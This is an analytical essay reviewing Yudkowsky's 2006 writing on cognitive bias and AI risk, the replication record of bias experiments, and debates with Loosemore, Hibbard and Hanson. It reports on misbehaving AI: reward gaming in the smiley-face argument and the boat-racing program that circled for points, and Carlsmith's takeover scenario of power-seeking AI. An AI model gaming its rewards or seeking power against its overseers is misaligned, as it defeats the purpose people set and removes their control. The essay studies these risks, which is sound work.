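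Yudkowsky had a point in a narrow sense. Oaksford and Chater mostly studied how people handle problems in logic, and their *Human rationality and the psychology of reasoning* places them in a British tradition of such research. But their subject was very close to his. Oaksford and Chater (2001) review experiments in which people make large, systematic errors by the standards of logic. In *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, they propose a "radical reinterpretation" of results like these, based on what works in everyday life.

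Oaksford and Chater's best-known example is a task in which people test a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Suppose the rule is that anyone who eats a certain mushroom falls ill. Logically, you should check people who ate the mushroom and people who are well, since only a healthy mushroom-eater could prove the rule false. Most people instead check those who ate the mushroom and those who are ill. Oaksford and Chater showed that this is sensible if both mushroom-eating and illness are rare. Nearly all the healthy people will have eaten something else, so checking them tells you very little. An apparent mistake in logic can therefore be a good way to gather evidence, and Loosemore was arguing much the same about Linda.

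They were awkward allies for Loosemore, though, because they gave probability the central role he objected to. They thought people looked irrational because psychologists had judged them by logic when people were really dealing with probabilities. Chater's *Online Publications* listed their forthcoming book as *Bayesian Rationality*. Yudkowsky dismissed them even though he too advocated Bayesian reasoning.

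Yudkowsky's boundary also doesn't fit his own chapter, whose section on confirmation bias begins with an experiment by Peter Wason, a founder of the British tradition. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Most tried only sets that fitted their first guess, and 21% found the rule, which was that the numbers had to be in ascending order. If Yudkowsky had looked up Mellers instead, he might have found the experiments she had refereed on the question they were arguing about.

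### Linda in Novamente

Ben Goertzel took a friendlier interest. That June, Yudkowsky had copied the discussion of his draft chapters to a mailing list on artificial general intelligence, where Goertzel wrote that the Linda problem reminded him of the shortcuts in his AI system, Novamente.

When Novamente had no better information, an early version multiplied the probabilities of two things to estimate the chance of both. This is correct if they are independent. But the system's concepts tended to group similar things together, so they overlapped more than chance would predict, and the estimates came out too low. Goertzel's team therefore used another rule when they expected some overlap:

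P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the two probabilities add up to more than 1, the system divides by 1 instead. Goertzel supposed that, given Linda's description, she had a 50% chance of being a feminist and a 0.1% chance of being a bank teller. Multiplying gives a 0.05% chance that she is both, and the new rule gives 0.0998%. Novamente would therefore rate "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" as almost equally probable, but it would never rate the second as more probable, because the rule can't produce a result larger than either of its inputs.

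Loosemore had suggested that the mind's shortcuts might be more powerful than strict probability, while Yudkowsky had suggested that they cause systematic errors. Goertzel's example shows that a designer can use a shortcut and still obey the conjunction rule. But the shortcut can be badly wrong in other ways. If feminism and bank telling were independent, the new rule would give almost twice the correct answer. Goertzel admitted that the rule was crude, and his numbers were only illustrations, so the example shows how one system was supposed to work but isn't evidence of how well it reasoned.

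### Back to Kurzweil

Little of this settles whether Kurzweil had made a mistake. More detailed predictions are less probable as a matter of arithmetic, and would be even if everyone answered the Linda problem correctly. To show that Kurzweil had committed the fallacy, Yudkowsky needed an example of Kurzweil giving a detailed prediction a higher probability than a simpler one it contained, and he didn't offer one. He conceded that one could make the same complaint about a detailed physics textbook, and that he ought to pick a particular claim and argue that it was wrong.

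Loosemore's remark about independent lines of argument matters more here than anything he said about Linda. A prediction becomes less probable with each thing it needs and more probable with each alternative way it could come true, as with the seven steps and seven dangers in the bias chapter. A book can contain the same number of details in either case, so a critic has to work out whether they are requirements or alternatives before multiplying their probabilities. Yudkowsky partly did this when he separated the prediction that someone will build AI from the claim that they will do it by copying the brain. He thought only the first was probable. That is a reasonable way to read a futurist, but his doubts about copying the brain had to come from what he knew about AI and neuroscience.

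By August neither man was discussing that. Yudkowsky was saying that Loosemore was too ignorant to know how ignorant he was, although he was finishing a chapter in which he warned readers to establish the facts before diagnosing an opponent. Loosemore had already diagnosed his opponents in his first message, when he suggested that AI researchers who believed in probability might blind themselves to evidence against it because of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. The question of whether anyone would build an AI by reverse-engineering the brain had dropped out of the argument on the first day. Loosemore was later banned from the list.

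## Have the findings held up, and do they apply to human extinction?

Yudkowsky expected some readers of the bias chapter to suspect that the experiments were badly designed. He pleaded with them to look up the original papers and assured them that researchers had already tried the obvious ways of making the results go away. He wrote this several years before psychologists began repeating each other's experiments on a large scale, often with worrying results. One project repeated 100 published psychology experiments. According to *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects*, 97% of the originals had produced a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats produced one in the same direction.

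Most of the effects in the chapter have held up better than this. But an effect can be real even if the usual explanation for it is wrong, and people who make an error about rivers or soup may not make the same error about human extinction.

### Anchoring, with and without the wheel

Anchoring, the pull of a recently considered number on a person's estimate, is one of the most reliable effects in psychology. The Many Labs project tested it in 2014 on about 6,300 people in 36 samples. People who first read that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet guessed an average height of 11,800 feet, while those who read that it is lower than 45,500 feet guessed 34,500. The true height is about 29,000 feet. *Online panels in social science research* also found anchoring on the Everest question in every sample. The effect was smaller among people who had failed a screening check than among workers on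 Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so careless answering doesn't seem to explain it.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results. The average effect is large, at 0.83 standard deviations, and stays large after correcting for unpublished failed experiments. But it shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number, when it measures a different kind of thing from the answer, or when people merely happen to see it. Paying people for accuracy and teaching them about the bias also seem to reduce the effect.

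These exceptions weaken part of the chapter's argument. Yudkowsky introduced anchoring with a wheel of fortune that produced a random number, and he concluded that payment and warnings made little or no difference to the effect. He then used anchoring to explain why the *Terminator* films influence discussions of AI. But a film isn't a number, and its audience isn't asked to compare it with an estimate. The anchors in Many Labs, by contrast, were true statements about the quantity being estimated, so someone who knew nothing about Everest might sensibly take 2,000 feet as a hint. Anchoring is therefore better supported than it was in 2006, though there is now less reason to apply it to films.

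Later experiments have also cast doubt on the chapter's explanation that people start from the anchor, adjust until they reach a plausible answer and stop too soon, especially when busy or in a hurry. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested the part about hurrying in four studies with 898 people, having published their predictions and methods beforehand. In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after reading that the true figure was above or below some number. Estimates averaged 1,567 kilometres longer after high anchors than after low ones. About half the participants had a two-minute limit and answered roughly twice as fast as the rest, but the anchors did not influence them significantly more. The time-limited group also didn't report feeling more hurried, which makes this a weak test on its own. The other three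 studies found no effect of time either.

Yudkowsky also wrote that a sign saying "Limit 12 per customer" makes shoppers buy more soup. His source is a field study that Brian Wansink and two colleagues published in 1998. In 2018 Cornell University found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers. This is a good reason not to rely on the soup study until independent researchers repeat it, though it doesn't prove the study wrong. The study is the chapter's only source for the claim that anchoring persists when people face real-world problems, but Röseler and colleagues cite other evidence for that claim, from research on experts' estimates of house prices and on the outcomes of negotiations.

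It is much harder to tell whether a particular person is prone to anchoring. Röseler (2024) collected the scores that researchers have used to measure this and found that most were very unreliable. Someone who anchors strongly on one set of questions may anchor only weakly on the next, so people who accuse an opponent of being "anchored" are usually guessing.

### Hindsight, technology and birds

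Hindsight bias has held up, but it is usually smaller than the chapter's main example suggests. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect in the drawbridge experiment works out at roughly twice that.

Finucane and colleagues ran the key experiment on the affect heuristic, using nuclear power and other technologies. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated it in two larger studies. Across three technologies, people again rated a technology as less risky when they rated it as more beneficial. But unlike in the original experiment, telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it was more dangerous.

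Yudkowsky feared that people who expected wonderful things from AI would assume it was safe, as he once had, and the new studies still support that fear. They give less support to the opposite worry, that seeing no use for AI will lead people to exaggerate its dangers.

Scope neglect is real, but the famous survey about birds makes it look more extreme than it usually is. In 2012 William Desvousges, who had led that survey, and two colleagues reviewed more than a hundred similar tests. In some, people would pay more to protect more of something, in others they wouldn't, and a large share had mixed results. A survey can pass such a test even if people would pay only slightly more to save a hundred times as many birds. It would be safer to say that people's offers rise far too slowly than that they don't rise.

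### Narrow ranges and late projects

People still give ranges that are too narrow. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. People were much less overconfident when they chose between two answers, so the results for ranges exaggerate how overconfident people are in general.

Soll and Klayman also found that people did much better when asked for a middle estimate as well as a low and a high one. Yudkowsky had blamed the middle estimate for the expert's mistake about Substance P, the imaginary explosive. The expert's range was probably still too narrow, but it might have been even narrower without the middle estimate.

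The planning fallacy has held up outside the laboratory. In one of the chapter's experiments, students named a date by which they were 99% sure they would finish a project, and only 45% finished by then. Only 8.5% of the more than 16,000 large construction and technology projects in the researcher Bent Flyvbjerg's records met both their budget and their schedule. Some of those underestimates may have been deliberate, since a low estimate helps a project win approval. The fallacy also applies mainly to long projects, because people often overestimate how long short tasks will take. It could mislead people about AI in either direction, because a team that expects to have safeguards ready in two years will probably be late, but so may a team that expects to build a dangerous machine in that time.

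### Fights on camera

The bystander effect looks quite different outside the laboratory. In a 2019 study of security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, Richard Philpot and colleagues found that at least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time. Victims were more likely to get help when more people were present, contrary to the popular idea that crowds stand and watch.

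The camera footage doesn't rule out that a crowd affects the people in it. If 16 people each have only a 14% chance of stepping in, and they act independently, there is a 91% chance that at least one will. Each of them might have been far more likely to step in if they had been alone, which a camera can't record. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined the results of experiments on more than 7,700 people and found that individuals were less likely to help when others were present, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies.

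The smoke experiment was more alarming because a group of three was less likely to report the smoke than one person alone. But smoke under a door is more ambiguous than a fight. If Yudkowsky was right that other people's calm faces misled participants in the smoke experiment, the camera footage of fights is a poor guide to how people would respond to an extinction risk, because most people can't see for themselves whether such a risk exists.

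### Does training help?

The calibration lesson in Yudkowsky's chapter had only partly worked. Better evidence that training can reduce bias came in 2015 from Carey Morewedge and colleagues, whose work was part of a programme to train American intelligence analysts. Some participants watched a half-hour video about biases, and others played a computer game with practice and feedback. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and 24% two months later. The videos reduced it by about 19% both times.

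One of the biases was the "bias blind spot", people's belief that they are less biased than everyone else. Yudkowsky had warned that learning about biases could give people new accusations to use against their opponents. The training reduced the blind spot, which suggests this outcome isn't inevitable, although the researchers didn't examine how people behaved in an argument.

In these experiments, people knew they were being trained and then answered questions much like the ones they had practised. In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested the training in conditions closer to ordinary work. They gave the game to 290 graduate students, some before and some after an unannounced business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Those who had already played were 19% less likely to choose the worse option. This is encouraging, but the case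 had a known right answer, and students were trained in an order set by the timetable, which is less reliable than random assignment.

### Is extinction worse than losing 80% of humanity?

When Yudkowsky finished the chapter, there were no experiments on the psychology of existential risk, so he had only his impression that talk of extinction made people forget the deaths involved. Later researchers found something closer to the opposite.

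Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, questioned about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. In a first group of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad, and most felt strongly that it needed to be prevented. The researchers then borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Almost everybody agrees that this order runs from best to worst. The question is whether the step from the first to the second is worse than the step from the second to the third.

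The first step kills 80% of humanity and the second kills the remaining 20%, so the first is four times as bad if only deaths count. Parfit thought the second step was worse, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would also destroy the whole future. Schubert and colleagues asked people which step was worse, using several versions of the question. The table includes only people who had ranked the three outcomes in the usual order.

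| Version | British public: second step worse | US public: second step worse | Oxford students: second step worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| With a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors will have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

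Schubert and colleagues concluded that people were thinking about the victims. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad when no human died, though among Americans the difference for extinction through infertility could have been due to chance. This seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's claim that in discussions of extinction "human deaths are suddenly no longer bad". Most participants seem to have cared so much about the deaths that they overlooked the future that would be lost.

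It is less clear that anyone made a mistake. Someone who cares mainly about people who already exist can consistently say that the first step is worse. The effect of the reminder suggests many participants hadn't thought about the future, but they may also have inferred from the reminder which answer the researchers found interesting. The promise of a wonderful future changes the facts, so a different answer is reasonable.

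### How likely before it comes first?

The newest research examines what people would do about the danger. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys and experiments from 2022 to 2024. Fewer than one person in ten said that extinction in the next hundred years would be good, so the acquaintances who told Yudkowsky that humanity might not deserve to survive were unusual. About a quarter called it neither good nor bad.

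Of 185 Americans asked a question that mentioned no other priorities, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But another 251 ranked it against seven other issues, and it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. The median American thought the chance was 5% and said it would have to be 30%. For 143 people in China, the medians were 15% and 40%. If only the number of deaths counted, a 1-in-8,000 chance of losing all eight billion people would be as bad as the certain destruction of a city of a million. Anyone who would make saving that city the top priority should then do the same for preventing extinction at those odds. The thresholds people gave were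 far higher, which looks like scope neglect. But people might also doubt that spending money would help much, or feel a stronger duty to those who are suffering now.

Researchers tried to change people's minds in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half began by considering a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability of extinction they required from 20% to 9.5%. But when they chose between extinction and issues such as healthcare on a scale from −3 to 3, they averaged 0.64 and the others averaged 0.54, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

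In the second, some of the 568 American participants had a 10- to 15-minute lesson on multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Most learned to do the calculation, but their priorities were almost identical to those of people who had no lesson. Their estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5% compared with 12% for people without the lesson.

This bears on Yudkowsky's 2011 claim that donors would keep choosing sick kittens until they understood things like scope neglect. The lesson was a fairly direct test of that idea, and it failed, though it lasted only fifteen minutes and so taught much less than years of blog posts could.

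Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own data give some reason to doubt this. The control groups' average priority was 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, which used the same scale two months later. That gap is about twelve times the difference the treatment made in the first experiment. The order of the questions may have caused it, since people in the first experiment had just imagined a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened. If so, priorities can change quite easily, and the researchers had just not found what changes them.

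### 5%, or one in 15 million

The estimates of 5% and 15% have a more serious problem. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, got a similar figure from 912 American college graduates. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI would cause it.

In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same group ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance of a coin landing tails, about a 1-in-300,000 chance of a person dying from lightning, and perhaps a 1-in-10-million chance of a random American newborn becoming president. People then estimated the chance of human extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The earlier estimates were 750,000 and 600,000 times higher,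 respectively.

This is probably anchoring again. People answering in percentages tend to pick a number between 1 and 99, and someone who means "very unlikely" may write 5. After reading the examples about lightning and presidents, the same person may give odds of one in several million. But the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which had the larger effect. Giving people the same examples as percentages could help separate the two.

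The format probably doesn't work by making odds feel less frightening. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally think a risk of "1 in 20" is greater than a risk of "5%". However, that research is about how people react to numbers they read, while respondents to the institute's surveys had to produce their own.

All the percentages in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues have this weakness, so the 5% figure means very little by itself. Their comparison between the estimated and the required chance is somewhat more reliable, because each person gave both on the same scale.

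*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues more broadly that forecasts of extinction from AI are highly misleading and have no authority without evidence. The follow-up supports this for the general public's forecasts, but it didn't include experts who have thought about the question for years and may have steadier views. An unreliable estimate also gives no reason to think the true risk is low.

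### Headlines and a talk at Harvard

Film-makers and journalists may still influence what people think about AI, even if anchoring is the wrong explanation. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some people read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms, its benefits, or nothing at all. The headlines about the threat to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, though the effect was less certain on a ten-point scale.

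This is a closer test of Yudkowsky's claim about stories than any he had, and it found a small increase in fear. That increase isn't obviously an error, since people can reasonably learn from what looks like news. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs, than to threaten humanity, whichever headlines they read. The frightening headlines did not consistently make them care less about the immediate harms.

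A longer presentation had a larger effect on some people. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the institute Yudkowsky helped found, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Yudkowsky wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him. Before the event, the median answer among 89 people was about a 50% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Afterwards, the median was about 70%.

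The median overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, most of them 15 or 20 points wide, so the median could shift by 20 points if a few people moved up one range. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer and none gave a lower one. Two of the ten self-described experts gave a lower answer, and none gave a higher one.

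These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and one of the researchers was the speaker. The answer options may also have raised the figures. Five of the seven ranges began at 20% or higher, and someone who thought the chance was one in a million had to choose the same answer, "under 5%", as someone who thought it was 4%. The newcomers' answers may reflect good arguments they were hearing for the first time, or a persuasive speaker. Kestin and Soares could not separate the two. A talk by someone who thinks AI is safe would make a useful comparison.

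### Too little fear, or too much?

Writers on this subject usually say that our psychology makes us neglect extinction. In a 2019 book summarised in Quist's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, the journalist Bryan Walsh argues that the danger feels unreal because nobody remembers an extinction, and that sympathy fades as the number of victims grows. Some of the research behind this explanation now has weaker support. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which people had given more to one identified child than to a large group in need, but found no such preference among about 1,000 people.

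If people can't imagine extinction because it has never happened, they should give it a very low probability. Whether the results support this prediction depends on the answer format. People do give very low probabilities when they answer in the form "1 in X", but when they answer in percentages, their median is 5%, close to the 6% that specialists gave.

The errors can therefore make people either overestimate or underestimate a danger. People with high hopes for a technology see it as safer, and those whose neighbours are calm may see an ambiguous danger as a false alarm. Frightening headlines tend to raise people's estimates of risk, as does asking for those estimates as percentages. People who give too narrow a range of outcomes can leave out either disaster or safety, depending on their initial guess. Scope neglect affects how much people would do about a danger, but not necessarily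 how likely they think it is.

When psychologists in the 1970s asked people how many Americans died of various causes, they could check the answers against death records to see which were too high. No such records exist for human extinction, so researchers can't say which of the public's two median estimates, 5% and 1 in 15 million, is closer to the truth.

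## What changed in how AI risk was argued?

In June 2006, Yudkowsky replaced his book-length design for a safe AI with a chapter that begins with the mistakes people make about AI. In his announcement, he advised people to read his chapter on cognitive bias first. The version published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) still includes that advice. His reason is that many biases grow stronger when information is sparse. For AI, nobody has statistics like those for asteroid strikes, or a well-tested model like those physicists use to rule out some disasters.

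### What moved to the front

In *Creating Friendly AI*, the chapter on designing the AI's goals takes up about two thirds of the main text (pages 55 to 201). Yudkowsky begins his later chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", by saying that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". Before defining Friendly AI, he explains how people imagine AIs as human, trust designs they don't understand and underestimate intelligence.

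Much of this was already in the older text, which has 31 pages on anthropomorphism (expecting human traits in things that aren't human) and an interlude on film clichés. But in those passages he was mainly telling designers which human traits an AI would lack. By 2006 he was writing for readers of a book about global disasters, who had to decide whether AI belonged in it.

Yudkowsky also no longer had a design to offer. On 12 June 2006, he told Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2003, that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct. He said some of its criticisms of other methods still held, since it is "far easier to say what is wrong than what is right". In 2011 he said he had gone back to basics because his audience needed them. The 2006 message suggests a less strategic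 reason, that the criticisms were the part of his work he still thought was correct.

Yudkowsky had also stopped predicting when AI would arrive. In the August 2006 draft of the bias chapter, he recalled once giving a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, a prediction he now called "complete gibberish".

In the AI chapter's draft of the same date, Yudkowsky (2006) described cognitive biases as "settled science" and said that he knew of no major works on AI risk to cite. Starting with bias therefore let him base part of a speculative argument on published experiments. He cut this passage before publication, and the research on biases turned out to be less settled than he thought. Experiments on human error can't show that an AI would be dangerous, but they can show why someone's confidence that it would be safe deserves little weight.

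### Monsters and films

Yudkowsky's argument against picturing AIs as human starts with genetics. Suppose some piece of mental machinery needs ten genes, and each is present in half the population, independently of the others. Only one person in 1,024 will have all ten, so the machinery will almost never work and natural selection can't do much to improve it. Complicated machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone in the species has the parts. Because people share this machinery, they can predict one another fairly well by imagining themselves in each other's place. An AI need not share any of it, and Yudkowsky thought two AIs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

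He illustrated the mistake with old magazine covers on which a giant insect from space carries off a woman in a torn dress. Someone might object that the insect would prefer other insects. The artist could reply that the insect would notice humans' softer skin and re-engineer itself to like it. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want different tastes. The artist's explanation still relies on the human assumption but makes it harder to see.

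Yudkowsky cited a 1996 experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil as evidence. People who said that God could attend to many things at once retold stories as if God did one thing at a time. Another group made the same mistake, though less often, about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp. The experiment shows that people can picture an AI as human while believing that it isn't, but it doesn't show that they would misjudge the AI's goals, which matters more for safety.

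The argument about possible minds is also little help in predicting which ones people will build. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope argues that real AI systems will fall within a small part of the range of possible minds, close to our own, partly because they learn from human writing. This is a good objection to treating an AI as a random choice from all possible minds, but a weaker reason for reassurance, because a system can learn to write like a person without having a person's motives.

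The argument about films changed more clearly between the two texts. In 2001 Yudkowsky mentioned the agents in *The Matrix* as examples of obviously unFriendly AI. In 2006 he used one of them, Agent Smith, as an example of human error. Smith is calm and expressionless until he talks about his disgust with humanity, and then his face shows disgust as a human face would. Yudkowsky's opinion of such films didn't soften, and in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* he calls AI in film "universally awful". If he is right, a film about killer robots isn't evidence for or against their becoming real.

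### Cheesecakes, reassuring stories and stakes

Yudkowsky argued that some predictions about AI show what it could do but not that it would want to do it. In his example, someone reasons that a more intelligent baker can make a bigger cheesecake, so a superintelligence will fill the future with cheesecakes the size of cities. He found the same gap in the argument that we shouldn't build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity, and in the argument that we should build one because it could cure diseases. This was one of the fairer parts of the chapter, because it meant his own side also had to show what an AI would want.

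Other stories reassure people by adding steps. One hope was that, before anyone built an AI, scientists would scan a human brain into a computer and gradually improve it, so that the first superintelligence would be a trustworthy person. Yudkowsky pointed out that this would require a scan of every neuron, more computing power than the brain itself has, a detailed understanding of how the brain works, and a way to keep the person sane. He also argued that anyone with that much computing power and knowledge of the brain could probably have built an AI already, so progress towards the plan would also bring the AI it was meant to forestall.

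Since 2001, Yudkowsky had given risks more weight when more was at stake. In the bias chapter, he argued that doubling the stakes doubles the value of information about them. In the AI chapter, he applied the idea to planning, arguing that safety work designed for a sudden jump in intelligence will still be useful if intelligence grows slowly, but a plan that relies on slow growth could be fatal if there is a jump. For example, if a jump has a 10% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 1,000 units without preparation, using 1 unit on preparation that works would prevent an average loss of 100 units.

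This reasoning fails when both the probability and the stakes are invented. If the chance is one in a billion, someone can still win the argument by claiming that a trillion lives depend on it. Yudkowsky himself described this problem in 2007 and named it "Pascal's mugging", after a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens an unimaginable number of people. The case for AI safety therefore needs a reason, independent of the stakes, to think that the probability of disaster isn't tiny.

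### Tiny smiley faces

The first long argument about the chapter was about a technical question. Yudkowsky had used a 2001 article by Hibbard as an example of failure. Hibbard had proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines, as the source of their rewards. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it the most reward.

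Yudkowsky compared Hibbard's plan to a story about a neural network that the US Army had trained to spot camouflaged tanks. All the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story is probably a legend, as nobody has traced it to a real experiment. Yudkowsky then asked whether a superintelligence built on Hibbard's plan would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

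Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using such a network. He wrote that, in any case, a machine that could rearrange the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a person. On 7 June, he asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. He also asked for a fairer test, with a machine that kept learning what made people happy and would not gain by killing the unhappy ones.

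Yudkowsky replied that two pictures are easy to tell apart by their pixels, but the pixels don't show which pictures the trainers would count as happiness. He imagined an AI that had seen three smiles labelled as good examples and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labelled as bad ones. "A smiling human" fits all fifteen labels, and so does "anything shaped like a smile". The likelihood ratio between these two rules is 1, so by Bayes's theorem the examples favour neither, and the choice depends on the AI's prior. The trainers will discover the difference only when the AI meets a smiley face. Yudkowsky had already explained why this might be too late. A young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody thinks to correct it, and a superintelligent one can make enough of them to outweigh any number of frowns.

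On 15 June, Hibbard answered that people agree almost unanimously about what a human is, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. Yudkowsky had anticipated this too, writing that a machine that seeks signs of agreement might make tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

Hibbard thought it inconsistent to imagine a machine that pursues an absurd goal brilliantly. A small example from 2016 shows that this combination is possible. OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program drove in circles, hitting the same few targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. However, the program had no concept of a race. A system that has learned from people what they mean by happiness has far more information than fifteen labelled pictures provide,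 so Hibbard was right that intelligence would help with part of the problem. Whether such a system would then act on what people mean is a separate question, which neither man could answer in 2006.

The research on bias contributed little to Yudkowsky's argument against Hibbard, which rests on the example with the pictures and would be just as good if Hibbard had no biases. Yudkowsky also accused Hibbard of imagining himself in the machine's place, and of what Jaynes called the "mind projection fallacy", which is treating a fact about your own mind as a property of the thing you are thinking about. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, in turn accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason", a remark Yudkowsky was still quoting two years later in *Magical Categories*.

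The two agreed more about the importance of AI than this suggests. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard lists his 2016 response to a White House report that, in his view, underestimated AI's impact.

### A growth curve or a chain reaction?

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued with someone who knew the bias research as well as he did. He and Robin Hanson spent several weeks on Overcoming Bias debating whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts. ("Foom" is slang for the sudden jump.)

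Hanson argued from past trends. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth sped up about 250-fold in the first jump and 67-fold in the second, and another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But no single farm or factory took over the world in the earlier jumps, because others could trade with the innovators or copy them, and Hanson expected the same with AI.

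Yudkowsky argued from mechanisms. In the AI chapter he had compared a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom set off others. Let k be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, the total number that follow from one improvement, counting the original, is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

With k at 0.9994, the process dies out after reaching a total of about 1,700, but with k at 1.0006 it never stops. Someone who had watched only the years before k passed 1 would see no warning in the trend.

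A trend is a good guide as long as its causes continue, even if you don't know what they are. But Hanson had very little data for his trend, only three growth rates and two jumps. The reactor argument requires a value of k for AI, which nobody had. It also treats k as constant, although people usually make the easiest improvements first. Hanson objected that it is too easy to invent a theory of self-improvement when there is nothing to test it on. Yudkowsky replied that people who use trends have a similar freedom, because they have to decide which past events AI resembles.

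Hanson and Yudkowsky did not reach agreement, although both admired Bayesian reasoning and the economist Robert Aumann had proved in 1976 that ideal Bayesians with the same prior can't knowingly go on disagreeing. Yudkowsky later returned to the subject in a long paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which has a section on whether growth would be local or spread out. In the paper's last heading, he calls the whole question "An Open Problem".

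### Six premises and 5%

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument for AI risk into six premises about what would happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable and can plan | 65% | 65% |
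| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power against our wishes than ones that will but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

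Carlsmith therefore estimated the risk at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky distrusts calculations like this. He calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy" to divide an event into many stages, give each a moderate probability, and multiply them to get a small number. His example comes from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, but the method could produce one that was too low.

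Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the race, the chance of surviving any particular stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. The correct figure is much higher:

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 27%

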